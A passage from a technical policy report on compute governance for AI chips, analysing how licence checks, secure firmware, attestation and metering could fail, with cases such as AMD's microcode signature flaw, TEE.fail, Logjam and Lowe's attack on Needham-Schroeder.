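Owners need a warning before a chip reaches any limit that can stop it. A chip can easily report how much of its licence remains, but it should also report when the certificates it checks expire and how close its counters are to their limits. In Petrie's firmware design, a warning when 20 licence fuses remained would give an owner whose chip never lost power about four months to arrange a remedy. A chip cannot warn of a limit that nobody knows about, as with HPE's drives, so manufacturers should test chips with clocks and counters set forward, past every expiry date and beyond the longest life an owner might expect.

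Old and new permissions should both be valid for a time, as stored licences already allow. For signing keys, Red Hat released a Linux boot loader signed with both the 2011 and 2023 keys, so a computer that trusts either one can start it. An issuer could likewise sign licences with both its old and new keys while owners update their firmware. However, Red Hat warns that its loader will not start if a computer has banned either key. Under the same rule, double signatures would help an issuer retire an old key but not deal with a stolen one.

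An issuer can replace its signing keys rarely or often. If chips last about three years and a key is valid for ten, chips sold in the key's first seven years will be out of service before it expires. A long validity period suits designs with a key fixed in the circuit. An issuer could instead replace keys every year, so that its staff and the chips' owners get regular practice at it. Replacing keys every five years would combine the disadvantages of both, because many chips would need a new key and few people would have experience replacing one.

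A chip without a valid licence must still be able to accept a new licence, a new key and corrected firmware. The repair functions should check who signed a file and whether it is newer than the last one, but should not reject it because a signing certificate has expired. Only the licence has to expire for the regulator to keep control. The drawback is that a thief could keep using an old signing key until the chips received an instruction to reject it. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer should let a sample lapse completely and confirm that an ordinary operator can restore it.

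Finally, someone must be responsible for each renewal and have the information to carry it out. O2 had a legal duty to keep its network running, but only Ericsson knew about the certificate. Ofcom now expects operators to ask suppliers how they manage certificates, and stresses that outsourcing does not remove an operator's obligations. With Secure Boot, Microsoft issued the new certificates, but some owners also needed firmware from a manufacturer that no longer supported their computers. A chip licensing law could prevent such gaps by making the issuer responsible for licences and the manufacturer responsible for firmware and its keys for as long as the chips remain in use. It would also need to name a successor for each, since a company or government agency could close while the chips still need renewals.

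## Flaws in server and processor firmware

A firmware flaw can stop a machine by accident, as happened with HPE's drives, or let an outsider stop it on purpose. Governance code would run on servers that already contain privileged code in the management controller, the main processor and the AI chips. Researchers have found serious flaws in all three places, and some of the fixes have also caused outages.

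### Server management controllers

Data centres would depend on management controllers to restore governed chips remotely after a fault. Many server makers use the same controller firmware, AMI's MegaRAC. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed an authentication flaw in MegaRAC that could give an outsider full control of a server without a password. According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, an intruder could then install altered firmware, make servers restart endlessly or permanently damage their components.

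AMI had already patched a similar flaw that Eclypsium reported in 2023. The patch fixed the original problem, but the new flaw later appeared where several internal components meet. Eclypsium couldn't tell whether an incomplete patch or a change elsewhere caused it. Either way, the flaw fits the claim by Abelson and colleagues that interacting features create weaknesses.

AMI had released patches by 11 March 2025, but each server maker had to build them into its own update. Operators then had to take machines out of service to install that update. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw affected more than a dozen manufacturers. Eclypsium found only about 1,000 controllers exposed on the public internet, because careful operators keep them on internal networks. An intruder who got into such a network could still send commands to every vulnerable controller on it.

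In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation but did not describe the attacks, so the listing does not show that anyone destroyed servers this way. Eclypsium sells products that detect such flaws, which gives it a reason to stress the worst case.

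### Intel's Management Engine

Many Intel-based computers contain a Management Engine, a small processor with its own firmware that works independently of the operating system. On business computers it lets administrators control the machine remotely. In May 2017 Intel disclosed a flaw that could let someone on the network without privileges take control of these remote-management features (Intel, 2017). The flaw affected firmware for seven generations of Core processors, but not servers that used Intel's separate server firmware.

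In November, Intel (2017) announced further firmware flaws after reports from outside researchers prompted a full review. Several were buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. An attacker could crash the machine or run code that neither the user nor the operating system could see.

If the manufacturer had turned on a recommended write protection, exploiting most of the November flaws required physical access to the memory that held the firmware. That requirement is reassuring for a company worried about outsiders, but it does not help a regulator worried about the owner, who can open the machine at any time.

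The repair was slow because computer makers had customised the firmware, so Intel could not issue one update for everyone. Owners had to wait for their manufacturer to release one, and Intel planned no update for the two oldest affected versions because it no longer supported them. If a licence issuer had required patched firmware, honest owners running those versions would have lost the use of their hardware.

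### AMD and Intel microcode

Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Manufacturers update it to fix faults in chips they have already sold. AMD signs its updates, but researchers at Google found that its processors checked the signatures with an unsuitable function. The check needed a cryptographic hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint without using a secret. AMD used a function designed for people who share a secret key, and anyone who has that key can produce a different file with the same fingerprint.

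Every processor used the same key to perform the check, so anyone who learned it from one chip could defeat the check on all the others. Google concluded that such a key could not stay secret forever, in an explanation quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. According to AMD, an attacker would need administrator privileges to load false microcode. As with Intel's flaws, that requirement would not stop the owner of a governed chip.

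Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix 83 days later. A motherboard maker revealed the flaw in January 2025 by listing the fix on a public download page. Google and AMD disclosed it on 3 February, 131 days after Google's report. In April, AMD added its newest processor generation to the affected list. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug* reported that, weeks later, only one motherboard manufacturer had an update ready for some of its boards, because each manufacturer had to test the new firmware on every model.

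The repair was still causing difficulties in April 2026. *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the makers of the Linux distribution Ubuntu, explains that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer. Without it, the processor cannot verify the new signature format and so cannot load newer microcode, even for unrelated problems. Older versions of Linux that try to load it may trigger a processor fault or revert to the outdated microcode in the start-up firmware. AMD's solution has updated systems detect the old firmware and load the last compatible release, from October 2025. Those machines keep running without later corrections, but a governed chip might have to stop if the rules required a newer version.

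A microcode update meant to fix a security flaw can itself make computers fail. In January 2018 Intel issued updates against Spectre, a newly disclosed way to steal data by exploiting how processors predict which instructions come next. Some computers then began rebooting unexpectedly. On 22 January Intel told manufacturers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the updates, and Microsoft soon released a Windows update that turned off the protection causing the reboots. Binarly (2025), a firmware-security company, cited the episode in warning that microcode updates can harm reliability and performance.

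Intel could withdraw the updates because its customers could go back to the previous version. On a governed chip, rollback protection could have prevented them from going back.

### Nvidia's firmware and drivers

Nvidia sells its data-centre GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, on boards that hold eight GPUs and a separate controller. In early 2025 it fixed two flaws in boards from the H100's generation. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, one of them let someone with administrator access to the server's management controller also take over the board's controller. An attacker who broke in through a flaw like MegaRAC's could therefore have reached the equipment that manages the AI chips.

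The other flaw was in the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. A customer renting the GPU could put it into a faulty state and perhaps make it unavailable, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database. Of these cases, this is the closest to a wrongful stop of an AI chip, because a customer could make the operator lose the use of a chip.

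Two later flaws involved debugging functions, which engineers use to examine a chip that isn't working. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a configuration mistake in the vBIOS that could open an unsafe level of debug access. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) describes a debug mode in a B300 microcontroller that could override hardware locks. Both flaws could interrupt service, although the first was rated medium severity and the second low. Permanently closing debug access would make a licence check harder to bypass, but it would also make it harder to diagnose a chip that had been stopped by mistake.

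Drivers, the programs through which the operating system uses a GPU, have similar problems. Nvidia fixed 14 flaws in its drivers in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst could let an attacker run code or crash the system. SecurityWeek reported that AMD's Linux GPU driver might fail to check a data reference before using it, which could crash the computer. AMD released fixes for its Instinct AI chips in July and planned to release them for some embedded processors in October.

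Operators have these problems without any licensing, and a governance stack would add to the existing rate of failure. The bulletins don't measure that rate, because they list discovered flaws rather than the hours of work customers lost. They show that Nvidia, which has far more money than most software companies, still ships firmware and drivers with flaws that can stop its chips.

### Why the flaws persist

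Much firmware is written in C, a programming language that is fast and needs little memory but does not stop a program from reading or writing the wrong part of memory. Intel's buffer overflows were errors of this type. The worst flaw in Nvidia's May 2026 driver update was too, because the program used memory after releasing it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) records another, an out-of-bounds write in the firmware of Nvidia's DGX Spark computer.

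Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, but they protect confidentiality better than availability. A Rust program that made CrowdStrike's mistake would normally halt instead of reading past the end of the list. A licence check that halted this way would give an attacker nothing, but it would still stop an honest owner's chip unless the programmer had planned for the error. A memory-safe language also would not have prevented AMD from choosing the wrong function.

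Closed code makes flaws harder for outsiders to find, but it may hinder independent researchers more than a government trying to bypass a licence check. Eclypsium noted that MegaRAC's firmware files were not encrypted, so people could reconstruct the program from them. A government could pay a team to do this for months, while an independent researcher looking for faults that might hurt honest owners would rarely have that much time.

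Patches arrive slowly because they pass through several companies, and operators sometimes have good reasons to delay them. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, someone responsible for a financial company's GPU servers asked whether the worst flaw in the May update had to be fixed. The servers had no outside network connection, and an attacker would have needed local access. Dell, which made the servers, had passed the question on, and the poster had no support contract with Nvidia. Waiting might have been sensible, but a governance stack that enforced updates would take away that choice.

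Without rollback protection, attackers may be able to undo an installed patch. Binarly points out that they can use a documented method of reversing microcode updates to restore vulnerable versions, which still have valid signatures. A manufacturer may also hesitate to advance the rollback counter after an experience like Intel's in 2018.

Only the MegaRAC flaw clearly illustrates the 2015 argument about interacting features. Most of the others were ordinary programming errors, configuration mistakes or, at AMD, a poor choice of cryptographic function. Developers of governance code would make such mistakes too, even in a stack with few interactions.

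### Shared flaws and attacks on single chips

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argues that controls on AI chips must be nearly perfect to have lasting value, because one software flaw can defeat the controls on every chip that contains it. Once an attacker has found the flaw, they can exploit it on more chips at almost no extra cost. If they instead have to extract a different key from each chip with custom equipment, the cost rises linearly with the number of chips, which Rohlf considers the best a defender can hope for.

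Petrie's embedded design assumes that the attacker is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it can spend at most $100,000 a chip. A physical attack that cost more than that per chip would exceed the budget. If a software flaw cost $10 million to find, the cost would be $1,000 a chip for 10,000 chips and $100 a chip for 100,000.

Physical attacks also take less effort per chip when chips share a secret key. The AMD processors had the same key, so an attacker could have spent months extracting it from one of them in a laboratory and then used it on the rest. Manufacturers can prevent this by giving every chip its own key.

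Rohlf is concerned about evasion, but shared code also causes correlated failures. Moving the licence check into silicon does not prevent them, because all chips of the same model have the same circuits. It removes some routes for attackers, but makes any remaining design flaw permanent.

Patches would also burden honest owners the most. Rohlf notes that patching would be difficult because the chips would be in an adversary's hands. A smuggler using a flaw to avoid licensing would refuse the patch for as long as possible, while a legitimate data centre would install it, lose working time to the restart and risk new faults.

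### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

AI has made flaws much quicker to find. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the letter, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also covered, the companies added that AI is giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

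Before a governed chip is released, its manufacturer has an advantage over attackers because it can run AI tools on the original source code, while they have to start from the finished firmware. The manufacturer can also use these tools to look for both ways to cheat and faults that stop legitimate work, such as a valid licence that crashes the licence check. After release, an attacker needs only one working flaw, and AI reduces the skilled labour needed to search closed code.

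AI shortens only part of the repair. AMD took 83 days to give its customers a fix for the microcode flaw, but Ubuntu was still preparing the necessary changes for its older releases 14 months after public disclosure. Even if AI had written AMD's fix in a day, board makers would still have had to test it on their boards and operators to schedule restarts.

Finding flaws faster would therefore put pressure on testing. If a manufacturer had to issue urgent firmware every two weeks instead of every three months, it would have about 26 chances a year to release a bad version instead of four. Each release would also have less time in a staged rollout, since two weeks is barely long enough for two renewals of Petrie's example licence. AI could make each release less risky by generating more tests, but the risk per release would have to fall to less than a sixth of its previous level to keep the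 yearly total from rising.

### Cryptography fixed in silicon

A firmware update can replace faulty code, but it cannot change the issuer's public key or the signature check in Petrie's embedded design, because both are circuits. Petrie made the key permanent partly to prevent anyone from setting it wrongly after manufacture. Secure boot usually has a permanent part too, because a chip needs some unchangeable code to check the first firmware it loads. These designs depend on their signature schemes remaining secure for as long as the chips are in use.

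On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so better programming would not remove them. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any proposed chip design uses one. They also said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

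If someone did learn to forge signatures under a scheme that a chip uses, the effect would depend on what the signatures protect and whether the chip can change schemes:

| What the signature protects | What a forger could do | If an update can change the scheme | If the scheme is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Approve work on any chip | The manufacturer switches to a sound scheme | The chip accepts forged licences for life |
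| Firmware | Load any code, including code that disables the chip | The manufacturer switches schemes, if it acts before an attacker does | The chip accepts forged firmware for life |
| Reports to the issuer | Invent a chip's identity or usage | The chip signs later reports with a sound scheme | Its genuine reports no longer prove anything |

A broken licence scheme fails open, so it would not stop any chips by itself, but the issuer's response might. If the issuer of Petrie's embedded licences stopped signing because forgeries were circulating, honest owners' chips would stop within days, while dishonest owners would keep running on forged licences. Continuing to sign would do less harm, even though the licences would no longer restrain anyone. A regulator could also order owners to replace the chips, but the burden would fall on those who complied.

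A break in the scheme that protects firmware is more dangerous to honest owners than a break in the one that protects licences, although an attacker would still need a way to deliver the forged firmware, such as a hijacked management controller. If the same scheme protected both, the manufacturer could not safely repair the licence system through an update, because attackers could forge updates too.

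Petrie's mixture of security blocks would help here because the blocks would use different signature schemes, some of them resistant to quantum computers. A forger who broke one scheme would satisfy only the blocks that used it, so the issuer could keep signing every type of licence for honest owners without giving up control.

Post-quantum signature schemes would be difficult to fit into such small blocks. A signature under the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the type Petrie chose. Storing it in ordinary on-chip memory, at six transistors a bit, would take about 116,000 transistors, while Petrie's whole block has 40,000. A few larger blocks could use a post-quantum scheme, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to disable.

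The newer schemes may not last either. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no products in use were affected. In late November the company published a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA without breaking it in practice, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). A chip that takes two years to design, stays on sale for two and runs for three needs a signature scheme that will stay secure for seven years.

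On 2 December, the NSA advised identifying equipment that cannot receive patches and stressed that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength. Otto reports that new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A chip maker could apply the NSA's principle by putting two unrelated signature schemes in permanent memory and letting a command signed under both retire one of them. The chip maker would have to send that command before anyone broke the second scheme, and it could never correct the extra code, because permanent memory is the one part of the chip it cannot change.

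## Security failures when sound mechanisms are combined

Two mechanisms can each meet their own specification and still fail when combined, because each relies on an assumption that the other can break. These composition failures differ from most of the flaws that researchers have found in server and chip firmware, which were mistakes inside one component and disappeared when that component was corrected.

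Abelson and colleagues give the example of combining authenticated encryption with key escrow, or key recovery. Authenticated encryption uses one key both to hide a message and to show who sent it. It can show the sender only because nobody except the two correspondents has the key. Key escrow gives a third party a copy, so even when both mechanisms work as intended, the third party can also forge messages that appear to come from one of the correspondents.

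A specification guarantees a result if some assumption holds. In an ordinary bug, the assumption holds but the component does not produce the result. In a composition failure, one mechanism meets its own specification and, by doing so, makes the other's assumption false. An engineer can tell them apart by asking whether making one component meet its existing specification would fix the problem. That would have fixed Heartbleed, but it cannot fix escrowed authenticated encryption, where both components already meet their specifications and someone has to change one of them.

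In August, Intel (2026) announced an ordinary bug in the software library that checks attestation reports from its servers. The library could return too little detail for a customer's security checks, which might interrupt service, and Intel issued corrected software. A test of the library alone could have found this bug. Reliably finding a composition failure requires examining the parts together, because each part can pass its own tests.

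### What Canetti's theorem guarantees

Ran Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001) sets out a cryptographic theory of when protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages, can be safely combined. It compares a real protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the same job perfectly. For licence renewal, this party would take the issuer's decision and credit the right allowance to the right chip, once. The real protocol passes if no observer can distinguish it from the trusted party, except with negligible probability. The observer may choose everyone's inputs, see the results, direct the attacker and run other protocols at the same time.

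Canetti's theorem guarantees that any larger system that is secure with the imaginary party stays secure when a protocol that passes this test replaces that party. This holds however many copies of the protocol run at once and whatever runs beside them. Engineers could then prove each part secure separately, without examining every pair. Where it applies, the theorem is a strong answer to the argument that complexity defeats security.

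The basic version applies only if no copy of a protocol shares its keys or stored data. The proof replaces a real protocol with the imaginary party, which has no keys. If a second protocol uses the same key, the replacement changes that protocol too, and the proof fails.

Two protocols that are each secure with their own key can become insecure when they share one. Suppose a chip uses the same private key to sign attestation reports and to sign random challenges, which it does to prove it is switched on. An attacker could write a false report and send it to the chip as a challenge, and the chip would sign it.

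Canetti and Tal Rabin extended the theorem to some shared data in 2003. For signatures, their method adds a label to every signed message identifying its session. A similar label for each purpose would stop the chip's challenge from passing as a report. Shared keys are therefore manageable, but only if the designers know about every case of sharing and allow for it. The layers of a governance stack would also share firmware, memory, a clock and a power supply, and a proof covers only the sharing included in its model.

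For an honest owner, the theorem's more serious limitation is that it does not guarantee that a licence will arrive. The standard model lets the attacker delay or block any message, so even the imaginary trusted party delivers a licence only when the attacker allows it. A renewal protocol that never delivered anything could therefore count as secure. Commercial specifications can have the same gap. In a review of Intel TDX, which isolates a virtual machine from the operator of the physical computer, Google noted that availability was not among the security objectives because the operator can deny the virtual machine resources. A licence check built on TDX could therefore stop a chip even while TDX fully met its specification.

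### Four cases from encryption and telephony

#### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two people confirm each other's identity over a network. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can decrypt it. In the protocol's shortened form, Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number. Bob returns her number with a random number of his own, and Alice sends his number back. Only the intended recipient can read each message, so returning the right number seems to prove identity.

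In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest user, here called Mallory, could run two conversations at once. Alice knowingly starts one with Mallory, who uses it to impersonate her in another with Bob:

| Message | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to Mallory | Alice's number and name | Mallory |
| Mallory to Bob, posing as Alice | Alice's number and name | Bob |
| Bob to Alice, by way of Mallory | Alice's number and Bob's number | Alice |
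| Alice to Mallory | Bob's number | Mallory |
| Mallory to Bob, posing as Alice | Bob's number | Bob |

Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice. Mallory could not read the third message, but Alice decrypted it and returned Bob's number, thinking that Mallory had chosen it. Nobody broke the encryption, Alice and Bob both followed the rules, and each conversation would have been safe on its own.

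Lowe corrected the protocol by putting Bob's name in the third message. Alice expects a reply from Mallory, so she would see the wrong name and stop. Petrie's chip licences include a similar safeguard, because each names the one chip that may use it.

Needham and Schroeder had assumed that the system's own users were honest, and Lowe dropped that assumption. A 1989 formal analysis of the protocol by Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham had not revealed the attack. In 1996 Lowe showed that a program could find the attack by searching all possible message sequences in a small network.

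#### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip combined a strong cipher, Skipjack, with a 128-bit field that gave police access to encrypted conversations. The field held the chip's 32-bit identity, an encrypted copy of the conversation's 80-bit key, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip decrypted a conversation only if the checksum was correct, which was supposed to prevent people from using the cipher without police access.

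In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the Clipper chip's encryption without giving the police access. A user could generate a random law enforcement access field and check with their own chip whether it was valid. The field's 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so one random field in 65,536 would pass. Blaze's test device took about 38 milliseconds per try, so finding a valid field took a little over 40 minutes on average. The other person's chip would then accept the field, but the police would find no usable key in it. The delay made this awkward for phone calls but less so for stored messages.

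A 16-bit checksum is good enough to catch accidental damage, since it misses only about one random error in 65,536. But it could not stop Clipper users from guessing a valid checksum, because they had a chip that would check as many guesses as they liked. A longer checksum would have stopped the guessing, so Clipper is also an example of a single part that was too small. A licence check also lets the chip's owner try guesses, but the 64-byte signatures Petrie chose are far too long to guess.

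#### Export-grade encryption in TLS

In the 1990s, US rules limited the strength of encryption in exported products. TLS therefore included weak "export" options alongside its ordinary ones, and many web servers still accepted the weak options in 2015. Modern browsers no longer requested them, so they should have been harmless.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) describes the Logjam attack. An attacker between the browser and the server changes the browser's request to ask for the export version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The server replies with a weak 512-bit number and signs it. The signature covers the number but not which version of Diffie-Hellman the server is using, so the browser takes the reply as an answer to its original request and accepts the weak number.

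To detect such changes, each side in TLS ends the negotiation by sending a check on all the earlier messages, protected by the secret they have just agreed. But an attacker who can work out a weak secret in time can forge that check too. After a week of preparation against one widely used 512-bit number, Adrian and colleagues could recover individual secrets in about a minute. Among the million most popular sites, they could attack connections to about 7% of those that used encryption.

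The signature, the final check and the export option all worked as their designers had specified. The FREAK attack of the same year also used leftover export options, but it relied on an ordinary bug that made browsers accept a weak key they had not requested. Chip licensing could have a similar problem if a manufacturer kept supporting an old licence format so that customers could use up their existing licences. An owner might then present every licence in the old format to avoid a check that exists only in the new one.

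#### The Athens wiretap

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the mobile phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister. They used an interception function in a telephone switch that Vodafone Greece had bought from Ericsson. Vodafone had not ordered the function, but Abelson and colleagues explain that an upgrade added it in 2003. Because Vodafone had made no arrangements for interception, it could not use related features such as auditing. The surveillance was discovered only when some text messages failed to arrive.

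The interception function could work properly only if someone was recording who used it, but the upgrade installed it without that record-keeping. The missing records explain why nobody noticed the intruders, though not how they gained access to the switch.

A chip maker might ship the same firmware worldwide, with the licence check switched off in countries where the law did not require it. If an intruder or a faulty update switched the check on, chips in those countries would stop working. Their owners would have no issuer to contact, no stored licences and no tools for loading them, so they would be worse prepared than owners who had used licences for years.

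In all four cases, the failure let someone read, forge or hide something, while legitimate users' equipment kept working. These cases show that sound mechanisms can be insecure when combined, but they provide little evidence of how often such combinations wrongly stop legitimate equipment. Attestation provides more direct evidence because it can accept a compromised device or reject a legitimate one.

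### Attestation across two processors

An AI server usually has a central processor from Intel or AMD and several Nvidia GPUs. Both kinds of processor can provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The central processor signs a report on the virtual machine that will run the workload, and the GPU signs a report on itself.

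The attestation reports from the central processor and the GPU depend on each other. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running protected software on clusters, identifies the central processor as the trust anchor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after the whole chain of reports has passed. A failure in the central processor's attestation can therefore make a sound GPU unusable for protected work, and a false success can make an unprotected GPU look safe.

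In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm Synkhronix disclosed a false success of this type. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with physical access to a fully updated Intel server could obtain the key that signs its attestation reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. The researchers used the key to sign false reports for the central processor, and they presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Their workload passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

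The GPU report was genuine, and nobody had broken into the GPU. But the verifier relied on the central processor to identify the computer the GPU was working for. Mallory exploited a similar gap by forwarding a genuine message from Bob that did not name its sender.

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remained outside the scope of its protections. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. This position is consistent with their products' design. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards TEEs that give up resistance to physical attack in return for speed and terabytes of protected memory. A company renting a server can accept this trade-off if it trusts the cloud operator to guard the building. Under chip licensing, the operator may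 be the party that the rules are meant to bind, so the assumption that it can be trusted would be false.

#### Fixes and their side effects

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update, so they expect the weakness to last. Some users of TEEs have responded by checking that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or by accepting only processors on an approved list. *Mind the Gap*, a post on a forum for blockchain developers, describes a protocol in which the data centre operator, as well as the chip maker, vouches for the hardware. This helps only customers who trust the operator, so it would not help a regulator who suspects the operator.

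Chip makers have been able to fix some related flaws. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a malicious operator could forge attestation reports on AMD's newest server processors, and AMD released firmware updates for three generations in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD had known about the flaw since August 2025. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in an older AMD generation, which lets an attacker use software alone to extract the secret from which a processor derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could sign a report that falsely lists the latest firmware, so a report showing every update in place is weak evidence that the updates are installed.

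As with broken signatures, the danger to honest owners would come from the regulator's response. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all the server TEEs on sale. If a regulator stopped accepting reports from affected processors, honest owners would have no update to install and might have to replace their servers. A list of approved processors would do less damage but complicate repairs. If a technician replaced a failed central processor, the attached GPUs, often eight of them, would have no valid report until someone added the new processor to the list.

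### Conflicts inside a governance stack

Repair has already conflicted with attestation on Nvidia's AI chips. On some GPUs of the H100's generation, a diagnostic tool can permanently disable faulty memory by programming fuses, so the customer doesn't have to return the chip. But the repair changes the measurements that attestation checks. In an advisory, Nvidia listed five driver versions that might reject a repaired GPU, said that such failures were not a security vulnerability, and recommended a newer driver that recognised the repair.

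The repair kept the chip working, and attestation correctly detected that the hardware had changed. If a licence had required a satisfactory attestation report, the owner of a repaired chip could have been refused the licence. The case confirms that this type of wrongful stop is realistic, but it does not show how common it would be, because the advisory does not give the number of GPUs affected.

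This kind of conflict can stay hidden for months. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, when the protected work starts. If an issuer removed an old firmware version from its approved list, machines already running that version might keep working until a power cut restarted them all, at which point they would all fail attestation.

#### Urgent patches

A required update can make an uncompromised chip fail attestation, as with the Secure Boot certificates, because it changes the fingerprint of the installed code. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a 12-month overlap between old and new requirements. Whoever checks the attestation reports can apply the new requirements on the day Intel discloses a flaw, or follow a standard track that applies them at the end of the overlap. Requirements from 12 August 2025, for example, became standard on 12 August 2026.

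Owners need some of the transition year because some fixes require new start-up firmware from the server maker and a full restart before attestation can reflect them. Intel made five rounds of such changes between February 2024 and February 2026, although not every processor needed every fix. In the spring of 2026, three rounds were in their transition year at once. A regulator using the early track would fail honest owners who were still waiting for firmware from their server maker, while one using the standard track would accept code with known flaws for a year.

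The conflict becomes worse when several layers react to the same patch. Suppose an issuer of licences like Petrie's demands a satisfactory attestation report before sending more, and takes two weeks to approve new firmware. A serious flaw then forces owners to install version 8 immediately:

1. The chip restarts with version 8 and loses whatever remained of its current licence, as it does at every restart in Petrie's design.
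2. Its fingerprint no longer matches version 7, the newest on the issuer's list, so the issuer refuses to send licences.
3. The owner cannot go back to version 7, because the update advanced the rollback counter to keep attackers from restoring the flaw.
4. The chip uses up its stored licences and stops.

An owner with two of Petrie's 5.8-day licences stored could work for 11.6 days and would then be idle for about 2.4 days. An owner with three would have no interruption. Every layer would have worked as designed, and the owner who installed the patch fastest would be the first to stop working. The issuer could prevent this by testing the firmware before release, but an urgent patch leaves little time for testing.

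#### Retreating from a bad update

Rollback protection relies on newer firmware being safer, and staged rollout relies on the operator being able to return to the earlier version. Both assumptions can fail when a release closes a security hole but crashes under some workload.

Dependencies between products make it harder to recover from a bad update. NVIDIA's release notes for protected computing on its H100 generation give minimum versions for the GPU firmware, the operating system kernel and the attestation verifier. They include separate firmware for the H20 and H800, which NVIDIA designed to comply with US export limits. If new GPU firmware needs a new kernel and that kernel proves unstable, the operator can restore the old kernel, but the GPU's counter may block the old firmware that worked with it. The kernel's developers and the GPU's manufacturer could each have tested a sensible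 rollback policy without discovering that the two policies are incompatible.

#### Tamper response and maintenance

A tamper response that works correctly can still destroy a chip during a repair. Technicians and attackers both open enclosures, disconnect cables and replace parts, and a sensor detects the action but not the reason for it. Disk encryption caused a milder version of this conflict after the CrowdStrike outage, when a protection against thieves also slowed down administrators.

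O'Gara and colleagues suggest some defences that would make repairs harder still. One is pairing, in which components compare identifiers and will not work if the combination is new. Pairing is meant to stop people from moving chips from one product into another, but it would treat a replacement memory module the same way. Another defence derives an encryption key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure makes the key unrecoverable. This needs no battery, but a technician who accidentally bent the enclosure could lose everything encrypted with the key.

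A maintenance mode could set the sensors to allow a repair, but it would be an obvious target for a dishonest owner. If entering the mode required a signed permit, repairs would depend on the permit's issuer, and a chip too broken to communicate could not receive the permit.

#### Counting the pairs

With *n* mechanisms, each can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The four layers of a governance stack make six pairs, and it is easy to imagine a conflict in each:

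| Pair | How both could work and the chip still stop |
|---|---|
| Secure firmware and attestation | A required patch changes the fingerprint before the verifier has approved the new one |
| Secure firmware and licensing | Rollback protection blocks the last version that could read the owner's stored licences |
| Secure firmware and metering | Frequent patches force restarts, and each restart discards the unused allowance |
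| Metering and attestation | A repair resets the meter, and the verifier treats the lower count as evidence of tampering |
| Metering and licensing | A spare chip reports no use, so the issuer sends it no licences and it cannot replace a failed one |
| Attestation and licensing | The issuer needs a new report before it renews, but an unlicensed chip cannot run the code that produces one |

The last conflict is the most dangerous because it is circular. Once the licence has expired, neither waiting nor repeating the request will resolve it. Petrie's firmware design avoids the conflict by leaving attestation out of the licence check.

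A reviewer should examine all six pairs of mechanisms, but may find more or fewer than six flaws, since some pairs may have no conflict and others several. The number of pairs also depends on how the reviewer divides the mechanisms. Counting rollback protection separately from the rest of secure firmware turns four mechanisms into five and six pairs into ten, without changing the chip or adding any flaws.

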